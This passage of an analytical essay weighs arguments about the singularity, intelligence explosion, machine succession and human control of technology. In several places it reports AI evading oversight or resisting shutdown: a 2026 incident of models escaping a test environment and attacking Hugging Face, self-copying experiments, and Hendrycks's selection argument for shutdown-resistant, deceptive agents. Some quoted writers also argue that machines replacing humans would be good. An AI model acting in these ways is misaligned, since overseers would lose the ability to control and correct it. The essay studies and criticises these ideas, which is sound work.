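In the IEEE Spectrum report, Hawkins objects that exponential growth runs into limits of matter, energy and time. This applies to Good as well as to Kurzweil, and it must be correct in the end. The force of the objection depends on how far away the limits are, which Forethought considers very uncertain. If machines' ability doubled only ten more times after reaching human level, they would still be about a thousand times as able as people.

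Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacked a different part of the evidence in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006). One of Kurzweil's charts plots major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, by how long ago each one happened and how long it took for the next to follow. The gaps shrink steadily towards the present, which makes history appear to be reaching a climax now. Kelly pointed out that the chart would have shown the same pattern whenever someone drew it. Part of the reason is that each gap is measured to a later event that has already happened, so the gap after an event a hundred years ago cannot be more than a hundred years, and the gap after an event ten years ago cannot be more than ten.

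Kurzweil had tried to avoid bias by combining fifteen lists of events from different sources. But the lists all came from people who lived at about the same time and remembered recent events best, so combining them does not answer Kelly's objection. The price of computing is better evidence because it is measured by calendar date and does not depend on anyone's choice of events.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves accepted the hardware trend but doubted that it was enough. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they argued that human-level AI would need a deep scientific understanding of the mind, and that such understanding becomes harder to gain as it advances, an effect they called the "complexity brake". Kurzweil replied that the brain's design cannot be that complex, because the genome that specifies it would compress to about 50 million bytes.

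Engineers later built language models by training very large networks on text, without first working out how the brain produces language. Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong that AI had to wait for the science, at least for the many things that language models do well, and Kurzweil's argument about the genome turned out to be largely irrelevant. The brake may still be real. It is much the same as β, and could apply to the engineering of AI even if it does not apply to the understanding of brains.

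The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), combined several of these objections. Good ideas become harder to find. Keeping Moore's law going, for example, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A process with many steps can speed up only as much as its slowest step allows. Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as with chess ratings.

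The last objection weakens Kurzweil's argument more than Good's. If every doubling of computing power adds the same amount to intelligence, Kurzweil's exponential growth in computing produces only linear growth in intelligence, and nothing dramatic happens in 2045. In an explosion with r above 1, the doublings come faster and faster, so intelligence would grow at an increasing rate even if each doubling added a fixed amount. But Thorstad's first two objections are reasons to doubt that r would stay above 1.

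### Vinge's sharp break and Altman's gentle curve

Vinge expected an abrupt change, and wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had for thirty years been promising results within thirty years.

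Vinge explained the speed of the change by comparing it with evolution. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that did this much faster still would leave humans behind as humans left other animals behind. Vinge thought the change might surprise even the people who caused it, who would protest that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". It might then run away "beyond any hope of control" and end the human era within a month or two, or a day or two.

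He also described what would happen if he was wrong. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work, and no machine would ever "wake up". Hardware has kept improving, but that does not confirm the rest of his forecast, since hardware can improve without a runaway.

OpenAI's Sam Altman gave a much calmer account in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. He wrote that the takeoff had already started, but also that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly". He observed that people are amazed when AI writes a beautiful paragraph, and soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He predicted that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He argued that exponential progress looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back, but is one smooth curve.

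However, a smooth curve does not guarantee a gentle outcome, since growth in the 80% example is also smooth. For the first few years people would see AI double in twelve months, then in nearly ten, then in nearly eight, and might well get used to it. The first ten doublings would take 54 months, and all the rest would come in the last six. Altman's picture and Vinge's could therefore look the same for a long time, but observers could tell them apart by checking whether each doubling takes less time than the last.

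Altman's essay also describes developments that could cause a sharp break. He called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and wrote that if a decade's research took a year or a month, the rate of progress would obviously be quite different. He expects people to adapt, and they may, but people can get used to changes they no longer control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accused Altman of trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it clearly would not be.

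### The claims of 2026

In 2026 several leaders of the AI industry said in public that the singularity had begun or was close.

| Who | When | Claim | What the word seems to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | From January | The world is in it | AI is superhuman at many things |
| Demis Hassabis | May | We are in its foothills | The present era, which leads to AGI |
| Sam Altman | July | The world is in it | A gradual change that is already happening |
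| Jack Clark | October | We are in its early stages | AI works at the frontier of science, sometimes alone |
| Sam Altman | December | We are on the eve of it | AI is about to become much smarter than people |

According to Axios, Musk wrote that AI was "already superhuman at many things". His claim is the easiest to accept and the least informative, since even a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic. Good's argument would apply only if the things AI does better than humans included AI research.

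Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, ended a product launch with the remark about foothills. He afterwards told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that he used "the singularity" to mean "the era that we're in". He thought it was beginning that year because AI agents and coding had started to work properly. This definition does not quite match the metaphor, since foothills come before the mountain. In a talk reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that people would recognise the foothills in about ten years, and that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. Change on that scale would not require AI to improve itself.

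Clark told economists and bankers at an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok that he considers it "evident" that the early stages of the singularity are here, because AI is beginning to do frontier science (*In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, 2026). Yet in May he estimated that it was far from certain that AI would be able to build its own successor even by the end of 2028. These views are consistent only if the singularity can start before AI is able to do this. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he described an intelligence explosion as AI systems suddenly improving at blinding speed, but did not claim that this had happened.

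Altman's two statements seem to be in the wrong order, since he placed the world in the singularity in July and on the eve of it in December. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took the July remark to mean that AI could now improve itself, but the words it quotes are vaguer. Altman said that the world had reached the moment he and his colleagues used to talk about, not very seriously, over lunch.

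By December Sam Altman was describing something closer to Vinge's idea. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him saying on a podcast that the next models would be able to invent things that had been impossible to invent before, perhaps even space elevators or nanobots. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) also quotes him saying that it is hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do. He was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and he wanted limits on it. This is very different from the gentle singularity he described in 2025, when he hoped to scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully" through superintelligence.

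All four men lead or helped to found companies that sell AI, and claiming to make history helps those companies commercially. Axios called Anthropic's warnings partly "a positioning play". But the four men also see models before the public does, so their claims deserve attention, though their commercial interest is a reason to ask for evidence. Their evidence is mostly that AI has become very capable, which few people now dispute. On the narrower question of whether AI can improve itself without people, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* was plainer than any of the speeches: "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable."

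### Humans still set the goals

Critics of these claims say people are still in charge of the work. Axios noted that humans choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure. Brian Jackson, of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, made a similar point to Quiroz-Gutierrez about a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jackson agreed that escaping human control would be part of a singularity, but said that the models were trying to complete a task people had given them, that they had not set their own goals or learned to sustain themselves, and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

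This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that AI has become an independent power, but a weaker one to Good, whose intelligence explosion does not require machines to choose their own goals. In Clark's example of a fully automated system, a person tells the system to make a better version of itself, and it does. The person sets the goal, and the feedback can then run without further help. Favaro and Clark (2026), in Anthropic's report on self-improvement, said that in engineering people already need to supply only the goal, not the method.

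Human involvement would slow an explosion if it made up much of the work. Suppose choosing research directions and checking results takes a tenth of a project's time, and only people do it. Even if machines did the other nine-tenths instantly, the project would go only ten times faster, and making the machines cleverer would not speed it up further. The pace of AI research would then rise a great deal and level off for as long as companies kept people in those jobs. A company that handed those jobs to AI as well would remove the limit, and it would have a commercial reason to do so if its rivals were moving faster.

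## The view that machines will succeed humans

Some writers expect machines separate from humans to take over the leading role on Earth, and describe them as the next stage of evolution. Brooks thinks people can keep that role by becoming part machine, but these writers expect people to lose it even if some have implants. Many of these writers also think the change would be good, a claim that needs its own argument.

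### Butler's letter

The idea that machines will succeed humans had appeared in print by June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, when a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer who later became a well-known novelist, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about evolving machines. Butler's letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, traced the growth of machinery from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern*. He found that machines were progressing so much faster than animals and plants that he concluded people were "creating our own successors".

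Butler expected humans to live on as the machines' domestic animals, much as horses and dogs live with humans. The machines would treat humans kindly because they would need people to feed, repair and build them. But he thought this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves. He ended by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, and wrote that if people found this impossible, it would prove they were already slaves. His tone is playful, so it is hard to tell how much of this he meant.

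### Moravec and Minsky

Moravec proposed an engineering plan for this succession. His book *Mind Children* (1988) describes a "postbiological" world in which machines carry on human culture without human bodies. He called these machines children of our minds because they would inherit knowledge instead of genes. In a later essay for Edge, he described four generations of general-purpose robots, whose order he based on human evolution.

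| Generation | Comparable to | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | Carry out simple chores by following programs rigidly |
| Second | Mammal | Learn from experience which course of action works |
| Third | Small primate | Model the world and rehearse tasks before doing them |
| Fourth | Human | Reason in the abstract from that model |

Companies would build these robots for profit, starting with machines for transport and cleaning. Nobody would need a long-range plan, because evolution had already found an order of development that works. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec compared studying animals to looking up answers at the back of the book. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he likened factory machinery without computers to single-celled organisms, but called the parallel with evolution "loose".

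Moravec expected engineers to build animal skills first and add human-like reasoning last, but machines have not gained abilities in that order. He compared the reasoning programs of his day to shallow puddles and wondered whether anyone could build the reasoning first and the skills beneath it later. Language models came close to doing that, since they can write essays and prove theorems while robots still struggle in an unfamiliar house. Animal evolution is therefore a poor guide to the order of development, but this is a weak objection to the view that machines will succeed humans, because they could acquire the same skills in any order.

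Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, adopted Moravec's phrase in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994), answering the title's question with "Yes, but they will be our children". He argued that people would replace worn-out organs and then parts of the brain until they had made themselves into machines, so he saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". In his account, some of the machines that succeeded humans would be people who had changed themselves, whereas Moravec's robots need never have been human.

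Minsky wanted the change because he thought human brains had reached their limits. In memory experiments, people retained no more than about 2 bits of new information per second. At that rate, someone who learned for twelve hours a day for a hundred years would take in

2 × 43,200 × 36,500 ≈ 3 billion bits,

which is less than a compact disc could hold. It is a striking comparison, but the disc knows nothing. The experiments measured how much people could recall, and Minsky admitted that nobody had a good estimate for skills such as painting.

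### De Garis, Lovelock, Sutton and Casti

Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to build artificial brains, expected people to fight a war over whether to build machines that would succeed humans. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he called these machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. "Cosmists" would want to build them and would treat the work almost as a religion. "Terrans" would reject even a small risk of human extinction and would attack before the Cosmists could finish. De Garis thought the war would come late in the 21st century and kill billions of people. He sided with the Cosmists, though with misgivings.

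His forecast is hard to reconcile with the idea that succession is inevitable, because the Terrans could win. He also assumes that opponents would choose war over laws or protests. He reasons that nothing could matter more than the survival of the species, but people have faced the threat of extinction from nuclear weapons without starting a war to remove them.

James Lovelock, the scientist known for the Gaia hypothesis that living things help keep the Earth habitable, expected machines to succeed humans peacefully. In *Novacene* (2019), he used "cyborg" to mean an electronic being that designs and builds itself and has no human parts. He thought cyborgs would think about 10,000 times faster than people and might regard people as people regard plants. He still expected them to protect life on Earth, because living things help cool the planet and too much heat would threaten cyborgs too.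 This would give them a reason to preserve forests and plankton, but less reason to preserve people, who do little to cool the Earth. They would have this reason to preserve forests only until they found a better way to cool the planet.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has made the most explicit recent case. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave an argument in four steps:

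1. No single body speaks for humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession to AI, or to people augmented by it, is inevitable. The first step matters because competing firms and states would find it hard to agree on a halt. The argument depends most on the fourth step, which infers control from a lead in performance. Human dominance over other animals supports this step, but no animal designed humans or decided which of them could reproduce, whereas people do both for machines. The cleverest people are also seldom the most powerful in human societies.

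John Casti expressed less doubt than any of them. In the 2008 IEEE Spectrum report by Zorpette, Horgan and others, he said that the singularity was on a sound scientific and philosophical footing, and that "the only real issue for me is the time frame". He used the term to mean the end of human supremacy, so he was treating succession as settled. His comment is only a few sentences long and does not give his reasons. He added that humans and machines would then "go their separate ways", so in his view people could lose their supremacy and survive.

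### Prediction and approval

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, accepts much of the prediction that machines will succeed humans but does not welcome it. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) objected to technologists who see AI as humanity's rightful heir, including the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the Google co-founder Larry Page. Schmidhuber finds beauty in being a small part of a universe that is growing more complex. Page reportedly told Elon Musk that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people set digital minds free.

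| Writer | Will machines take over? | Would that be good? |
|---|---|---|
| Butler | Yes, in time | Unclear: he describes kind masters, then calls for war on them |
| Moravec | Yes | Yes |
| Minsky | Yes, partly as transformed people | Yes |
| De Garis | Yes, unless opponents win a war | Yes, with misgivings |
| Lovelock | Yes | Yes |
| Sutton | Yes, or augmented people will | Yes, if people prepare for it |
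| Casti | Yes, at an uncertain date | He did not say |
| Hendrycks | Likely, unless people prevent it | No |

Predicting that machines will succeed humans does not show that this would be good, just as the certainty of death does not make death good. Sutton has urged people to embrace succession and prepare for it, which makes sense only if their attitude can still affect how it happens. Edge's *Not Machines Plural, Machine Singular* predicts that *Homo sapiens* will be a historical footnote within a thousand years, and also says that everything depends on how the transition goes.

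Hendrycks argued that even someone who cares most about filling the universe with intelligence should want to go slowly. He estimated that each year of delay would put at most a few galaxies out of reach, whereas a careless start could lose every reachable galaxy.

### Would they be our children?

The phrase "mind children" makes succession easier to accept, because parents expect their children to outlive them and hope to see them do better. Moravec took the comparison seriously. In his 1999 book *Robot*, he wrote that people should give their mind children every advantage and step aside when they themselves have nothing more to contribute. Platt reported in *Superhumanism* that Moravec expected robots to displace people but was not worried, since the robots would love the people they displaced.

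Whether Moravec's comparison of robots to children works depends on what people value in their children. Adoptive parents love their children, so shared genes cannot be all that people value. Robots' lack of DNA is therefore a weak objection to the comparison.

Parents also hope to pass on knowledge and values. Language models already have much of the knowledge because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Values are harder to pass on, since a machine can describe kindness without being kind. A human child is born with much the same emotions as its parents because the same evolution shaped them all. *Instrumental succession* (2026), a paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, treats this as a basic difference between people and machines, since natural selection shaped human goals around reproduction, while AI systems are engineered. Machines might still acquire something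 like parental love or curiosity, but developers would have to train it into them or be lucky. Minsky saw part of the difficulty when he asked who should decide what mind children are like, a decision in which most people currently have no say.

Most parents care above all that their children are happy, and a machine that felt nothing could not be happy. Minsky dismissed this worry and accused philosophers of looking for a "magical spark" that nobody could detect. He thought that anyone who saw a machine change its approach when it got stuck, as people do, would certainly think it was conscious. They might, but they could be wrong, and the mistake would matter a great deal if machines replaced everyone who does have feelings.

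Moravec's comparison of machines to children is weakest on the question of who replaces whom. Children take over from parents who were going to die anyway, but machine successors would take over from the children as well. If a robot inherits a farm instead of the farmer's daughter, she has lost her inheritance, however proud the farmer is of the robot. Moravec's picture is more attractive if people live comfortably alongside the machines for as long as they like, but then the machines do not replace anyone.

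### Do AI systems evolve?

"Evolution" can mean no more than gradual change, as when people talk about the evolution of the car. Natural selection is something more definite. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for it, and Hendrycks checked AI against each:

- **Variation:** individuals differ. Many AI systems exist, and users give them different goals and limits.
- **Inheritance:** new individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers copy code, adjust existing models and reuse designs and training data.
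- **Differences in survival and reproduction:** some variants spread more than others. Developers copy and imitate successful systems and drop the rest.

AI meets all three conditions, but so do web browsers, which Hendrycks uses as an example. Chrome spread and its rivals copied it, while Internet Explorer died out. People don't generally fear browsers, so meeting the conditions does not by itself show that a technology is dangerous.

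Hendrycks therefore adds the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to favour selfishness. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, an agent that is awkward to switch off will tend to stay in use longer.

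The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematics of evolution, helps to show when this would happen. It gives the change in the average level of a trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is the level of the trait in each system, w is the number of copies the system leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term is selection, which is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers changes made during copying, such as retraining by developers.

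Suppose that 10% of AI agents resist being switched off, and that companies copy these agents 20% more often because they finish more of their work. After one round of copying, their share is

(0.10 × 1.2) / (0.10 × 1.2 + 0.90 × 1) = 11.8%,

and after twelve rounds it is about half. Now suppose that developers also remove the trait from some of the copies in each round. If they remove it from a fifth of the copies that have it, the share falls to 9.4% after one round and eventually to almost nothing. If they remove it from only a tenth, the share rises and settles at 40%. Selection for a bad trait therefore does not guarantee that the trait will spread, but developers have to find it often enough.

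### Breeders and feral machines

Butler had already noticed that usefulness to people did for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich turned this into an objection to Hendrycks. They argued that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that AI is a marginal case. Animals inherit their traits mainly from their parents and change in small, blind steps, while AI developers borrow ideas from competitors, redesign whole systems at once and have some idea of what each change will do.

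Boudry's talk *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* compared AI to domestic animals such as dogs, which people bred to be friendly and obedient. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that Darwin got the idea of natural selection from breeders. Breeding and natural selection are therefore similar processes, but they differ in who or what does the selecting.

Hendrycks's use of "selfish" is also too broad to show that AI would harm people. Wheat has spread its genes over much of the Earth by being useful to people, often at the expense of wild plants, so it counts as selfish in his sense. Boudry and Friederich call this kind of selfishness innocuous. Hendrycks needs a further argument that AI would spread by harming people rather than serving them.

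He replies that a careful developer can breed a docile AI, but another may sell a less docile one that performs better. By the time people discover a bad trait, they may depend too heavily on the system to withdraw it. He adds that training against deception may teach a system to deceive more skilfully, since developers can punish only the deception they notice. A dog has little chance of fooling its breeder in this way. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' society, also observes that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves.

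The replies show that breeding could fail, but not that it will. Buyers do not want an assistant that deceives them, just as they do not want a dog that bites, so competition also gives companies a reason to remove such traits. The dangerous traits are those that please the buyer but harm someone else, or that no buyer can see.

The dispute sharpened in 2026, when the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI". According to the abstract on The Living Library, they distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens in the open without human control. Steels was alarmed by how fast AI could evolve, because it could pass on acquired improvements instead of relying on lucky mutations. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reported that the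 three wanted human control over AI's reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry agreed with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that the deciding factor is who controls reproduction, but argued that the danger was further away than they suggested. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answered that even breeding, where humans control reproduction, can go wrong, because people can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broken into other computers to do so.

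These experiments are good evidence that AI could escape its breeders, but they do not show that it has begun to evolve. Müller and colleagues say that the copying did not result from evolution. A program that makes identical copies lacks variation, which is why Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as marginal cases. To evolve, the copies would have to differ in ways that they passed on and that affected how well they spread. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, asked for a reproducible test of when an AI system has reached that point.

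Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent machines that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. They disagree with Hendrycks about whether competition between companies is enough to produce such machines while people still choose which systems to copy.

### No next stage

Calling machines the "next" stage suggests that evolution has a direction and that later stages are better. Boudry and Friederich trace this idea to an outdated belief that natural selection drives life towards greater complexity and intelligence. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants in a particular environment. The lancet liver fluke, one of Hendrycks's examples, is very successful by that measure, but nobody calls it progress. It is a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass so that a grazing animal will eat them both.

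Moravec's sequence of lizard, mammal, primate and human looks like a progression because he traced only the evolutionary branch that led to humans. Most branches led elsewhere, and lizards are still common.

Someone can reject the idea that evolution is a ladder of progress and still predict that machines will succeed humans. Machines could displace people by being better at getting resources, just as an invasive plant displaces a native one. But then there is no longer any comfort in calling the succession "evolution". Hendrycks adds that unrestrained selection could be bad for the machines too, since it might trap them in endless conflict with one another.

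### Chaisson's coexistence

In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2014) also places machines in a long history of rising complexity, but draws a gentler conclusion. He measures complexity by the power flowing through each kilogram of a system. Stars and galaxies reach at most about 0.01 watts per kilogram, plants and animals between 0.1 and 10, and modern society as a whole about 50. A laptop reaches nearly 30 and a military jet about 10,000, so some machines are already more complex than people by this measure.

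He does not think this means the end of humanity. Animals did not eliminate plants, and he expects humans and machines to end up "neither merging nor dominating, as much as coexisting". He thinks the singularity would be one of many transitions, no more fundamental than the origin of life or of language.

Chaisson's measure does little to show whether humans or machines would dominate. The jet scores 200 times as high as the society that built it, but a pilot controls it. Chaisson says that the numbers do not measure intelligence. His examples of coexistence are better evidence, but he picked cases where it succeeded. He also writes that most complex systems have gone extinct, and that new forms may eventually supplant humanity as the most complex systems known.

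In *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg compare humans and AI to two microbes that fused long ago and gave rise to complex cells. People and machines might one day reproduce and evolve as a single individual, in which case neither would succeed the other. They regard this idea as speculative, and such a merger might not leave people with much independence.

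Coexistence is compatible with almost any balance of power. Horses coexist with humans, and so do gorillas, whose survival now depends on what humans decide. Butler's domesticated people would also coexist with their machines. He thought they might be better off than before, but they would no longer be in charge.

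## The view that people decide where technology goes

Every AI system exists because people paid for it, trained it and chose to release it. Opponents of technological determinism argue that a singularity would therefore result from human decisions, and that people could decide differently. This argument often runs three claims together:

- Technology has no will of its own.
- Societies can redirect it in practice.
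- Societies ought to redirect it.

Few people would dispute that technology in general has no will of its own, even if particular AI systems pursue goals, but this does not show that societies can redirect it. Every driver in a traffic jam would like it to end, yet no driver can end it alone. Vinge's case for inevitability similarly relied on competition between people, not on any will in technology. To answer him, his opponents have to show that people can make decisions about technology together, not just that people make the decisions.

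Even if societies could redirect technology, it might not be right to do so. Moravec wanted people to step aside for robots eventually, so he would not have wanted a ban, even one that worked. A ban might also delay cures for diseases.

### How the bicycle got its shape

Historical studies provide good evidence that a technology can develop in more than one direction. The best known, Pinch and Bijker's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), traces how the bicycle came to look as it does.

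The usual bicycle of the early 1880s was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing, whose pedals turned the large front wheel directly. Each turn of the pedals moved the rider forward by the wheel's circumference, so a bigger wheel made the bicycle faster. The Rudge Ordinary of 1892 had a 56-inch wheel and covered about four and a half metres per turn. Athletic young men loved such bicycles. But a stone in the road could throw the rider over the handlebars, and women and older men mostly saw the danger. Pinch and Bijker conclude that there were really two high-wheelers, a "macho machine" and an "unsafe machine". Designers who thought of it as the macho machine made the front wheel larger, while those who thought of it as the unsafe machine made the wheel smaller and moved the saddle back.

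The modern bicycle design took nineteen years to settle, from 1879 to 1898. By the end, everyone understood a "safety bicycle" to have low wheels, a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

Dunlop offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration, but it won because it was faster. Sporting cyclists did not think vibration was a problem, most engineers thought the tyre was a monstrosity, and messenger boys laughed at it in the street. Cyclists accepted it after a racing bicycle fitted with it outpaced all its rivals. Pinch and Bijker see nothing "natural" or logically necessary in this outcome, because people could have cared more about something other than speed, and a race track is a poor test of how a tyre performs on ordinary roads.

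The study makes a strong case that no inner logic led straight to the modern bicycle. It gives much less support to the claim that societies can redirect technology, because the safety bicycle came out of a contest between groups who wanted different things, not from a choice by society as a whole. These groups could decide how much speed mattered, but not which tyre was faster. Once some racers had air tyres, all serious racers soon had to use them. Vinge expected the same competitive pressure to defeat any ban on AI.

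The contest was also about which bicycle people would ride, not whether there would be bicycles. Some people opposed bicycles altogether and threw stones at cyclists or pushed sticks into their wheels, but they failed. AI could likewise take many forms, and several of them might still lead to superintelligence.

Later scholars have criticised the approach. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, accept that designs could have been different but describe the method as "agency-centered", because it explains outcomes by what groups do. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* questions whether the method deals adequately with conflict between those groups. Both criticisms matter for AI, since groups differ in power. Manufacturers had a reason to listen to women who wanted a safer bicycle, because those women were potential customers, but people who want no superintelligence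 have nothing to buy and have to rely on politics.

### Lanier and the self-fulfilling prophecy

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, defended human agency against "cybernetic totalism", his name for a set of linked beliefs about computers, minds and evolution that he found among his colleagues. He agreed with them that technology would soon bring huge and sudden changes but, unlike them, held that "individual people who do specific things" would always be responsible.

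Lanier called the habit of treating technology as autonomous "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy". An engineer who believes that superintelligence is coming anyway can conclude that working on it makes no difference. If enough engineers, investors and officials reason like this, they bring about what they predicted, and nobody feels responsible for it. The belief can also be convenient. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics of Superintelligence*, accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe, though this does not show that their forecasts are wrong.

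A simple example shows when Lanier's prophecy would be self-fulfilling. Suppose two laboratories can each race towards superintelligence or hold back. The table gives the value of each outcome to the first laboratory, and the second laboratory's values mirror them.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the other laboratory will race, holding back is worth 4(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + p. Holding back is better when p is below one half. Two laboratories that each think the other will probably race will therefore both race, although both would prefer that neither did. Lanier is right in this case, since a change of belief would be enough to change the outcome.

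Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner gains so much. Racing is then better whatever the other laboratory does, so belief makes no difference. This is the situation Vinge had in mind. A law that penalised a lone racer could bring the 5 back down to 3, but people would have to pass and enforce it, not just stop believing in inevitability.

Lanier also argued that humans would stay in control even if microscopic robots spread everywhere. He thought the robots would either run old software, evolve as slowly as living things do, or do new things soon but depend on people. This leaves out robots that do new things soon without depending on people, which is the case that worries those who expect a singularity. Lanier had some reason to leave it out, since he thought bad software would hold such projects back. That was more reassuring in 2000, before AI could write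 software.

### Joy's call to give up some research

Kurzweil's predictions alarmed Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) traced his unease to meeting Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998, after both had spoken at a conference. He feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species.

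Joy proposed "relinquishment", in which people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and give up some of the research behind them. In *Bill Joy at TED*, Danaylov (2010) quotes him calling this "the only realistic alternative". *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply to Joy, called the idea unrealistic and accused him of ignoring earlier work on the subject.

Lanier wanted people to accept responsibility for what they build. Joy's proposal, relinquishment, is more demanding because people would have to leave some things undiscovered. This is hard to arrange because the same research can lead to a weapon or a medicine, and nobody can withdraw a discovery once others have read about it. Relinquishment is more practical when the dangerous step requires a large, visible facility as well as an idea. Training the most capable AI systems currently requires enormous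 data centres, so relinquishment may suit AI better than genetic engineering.

### Control through use

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think people can stay in control without giving up any research. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, sets out their view. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that it has no part in determining its own future, and that its effects depend on institutions, as those of earlier technologies did. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

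Narayanan and Kapoor treat inventing new AI methods, developing products and deciding to use them as separate stages. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. People exercise control largely in the later stages. If a laboratory invents a system that can diagnose disease, a company still has to make it into a product, regulators have to approve it, and hospitals have to choose which decisions to hand over to it. Each of them can refuse, delay or attach conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work.

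*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects do not make AI continuous with earlier technologies, since the effects of something quite new could also be gradual at first. Also, hospitals and regulators can control only what reaches them, but an intelligence explosion could begin inside a laboratory.

Narayanan has since accepted much of this. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the continuity. In a Substack note, he explained why this is the framework's weak point. He expects companies to hand over to AI every task they can specify, leaving people to do the hard-to-specify work in between. This slows the process but keeps people in control, because they still see and direct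 all of it. Full recursive self-improvement would remove them from the process, so he thinks regulating it would be better than limiting computing power.

He does not think it is close. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected research papers that leading AI agents had produced. They also now say that institutions need serious reform, which is less reassuring than the original paper's claim that control needs no drastic policies. The two claims are compatible, since a society can reform its hospitals and courts without banning any kind of AI. But the newer claim does mean that ordinary institutions will cope only if people change them.

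### Refusing to build superintelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, wants people to refuse some kinds of AI before they are built. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that companies are close to building AI that is smarter than humans, general in its abilities, and able to act on its own. He wants governments to "close the gates" to that combination and encourage what he calls Tool AI, which would help people without replacing them. He points out that societies have already set limits on nuclear technology and on the bioengineering of humans.

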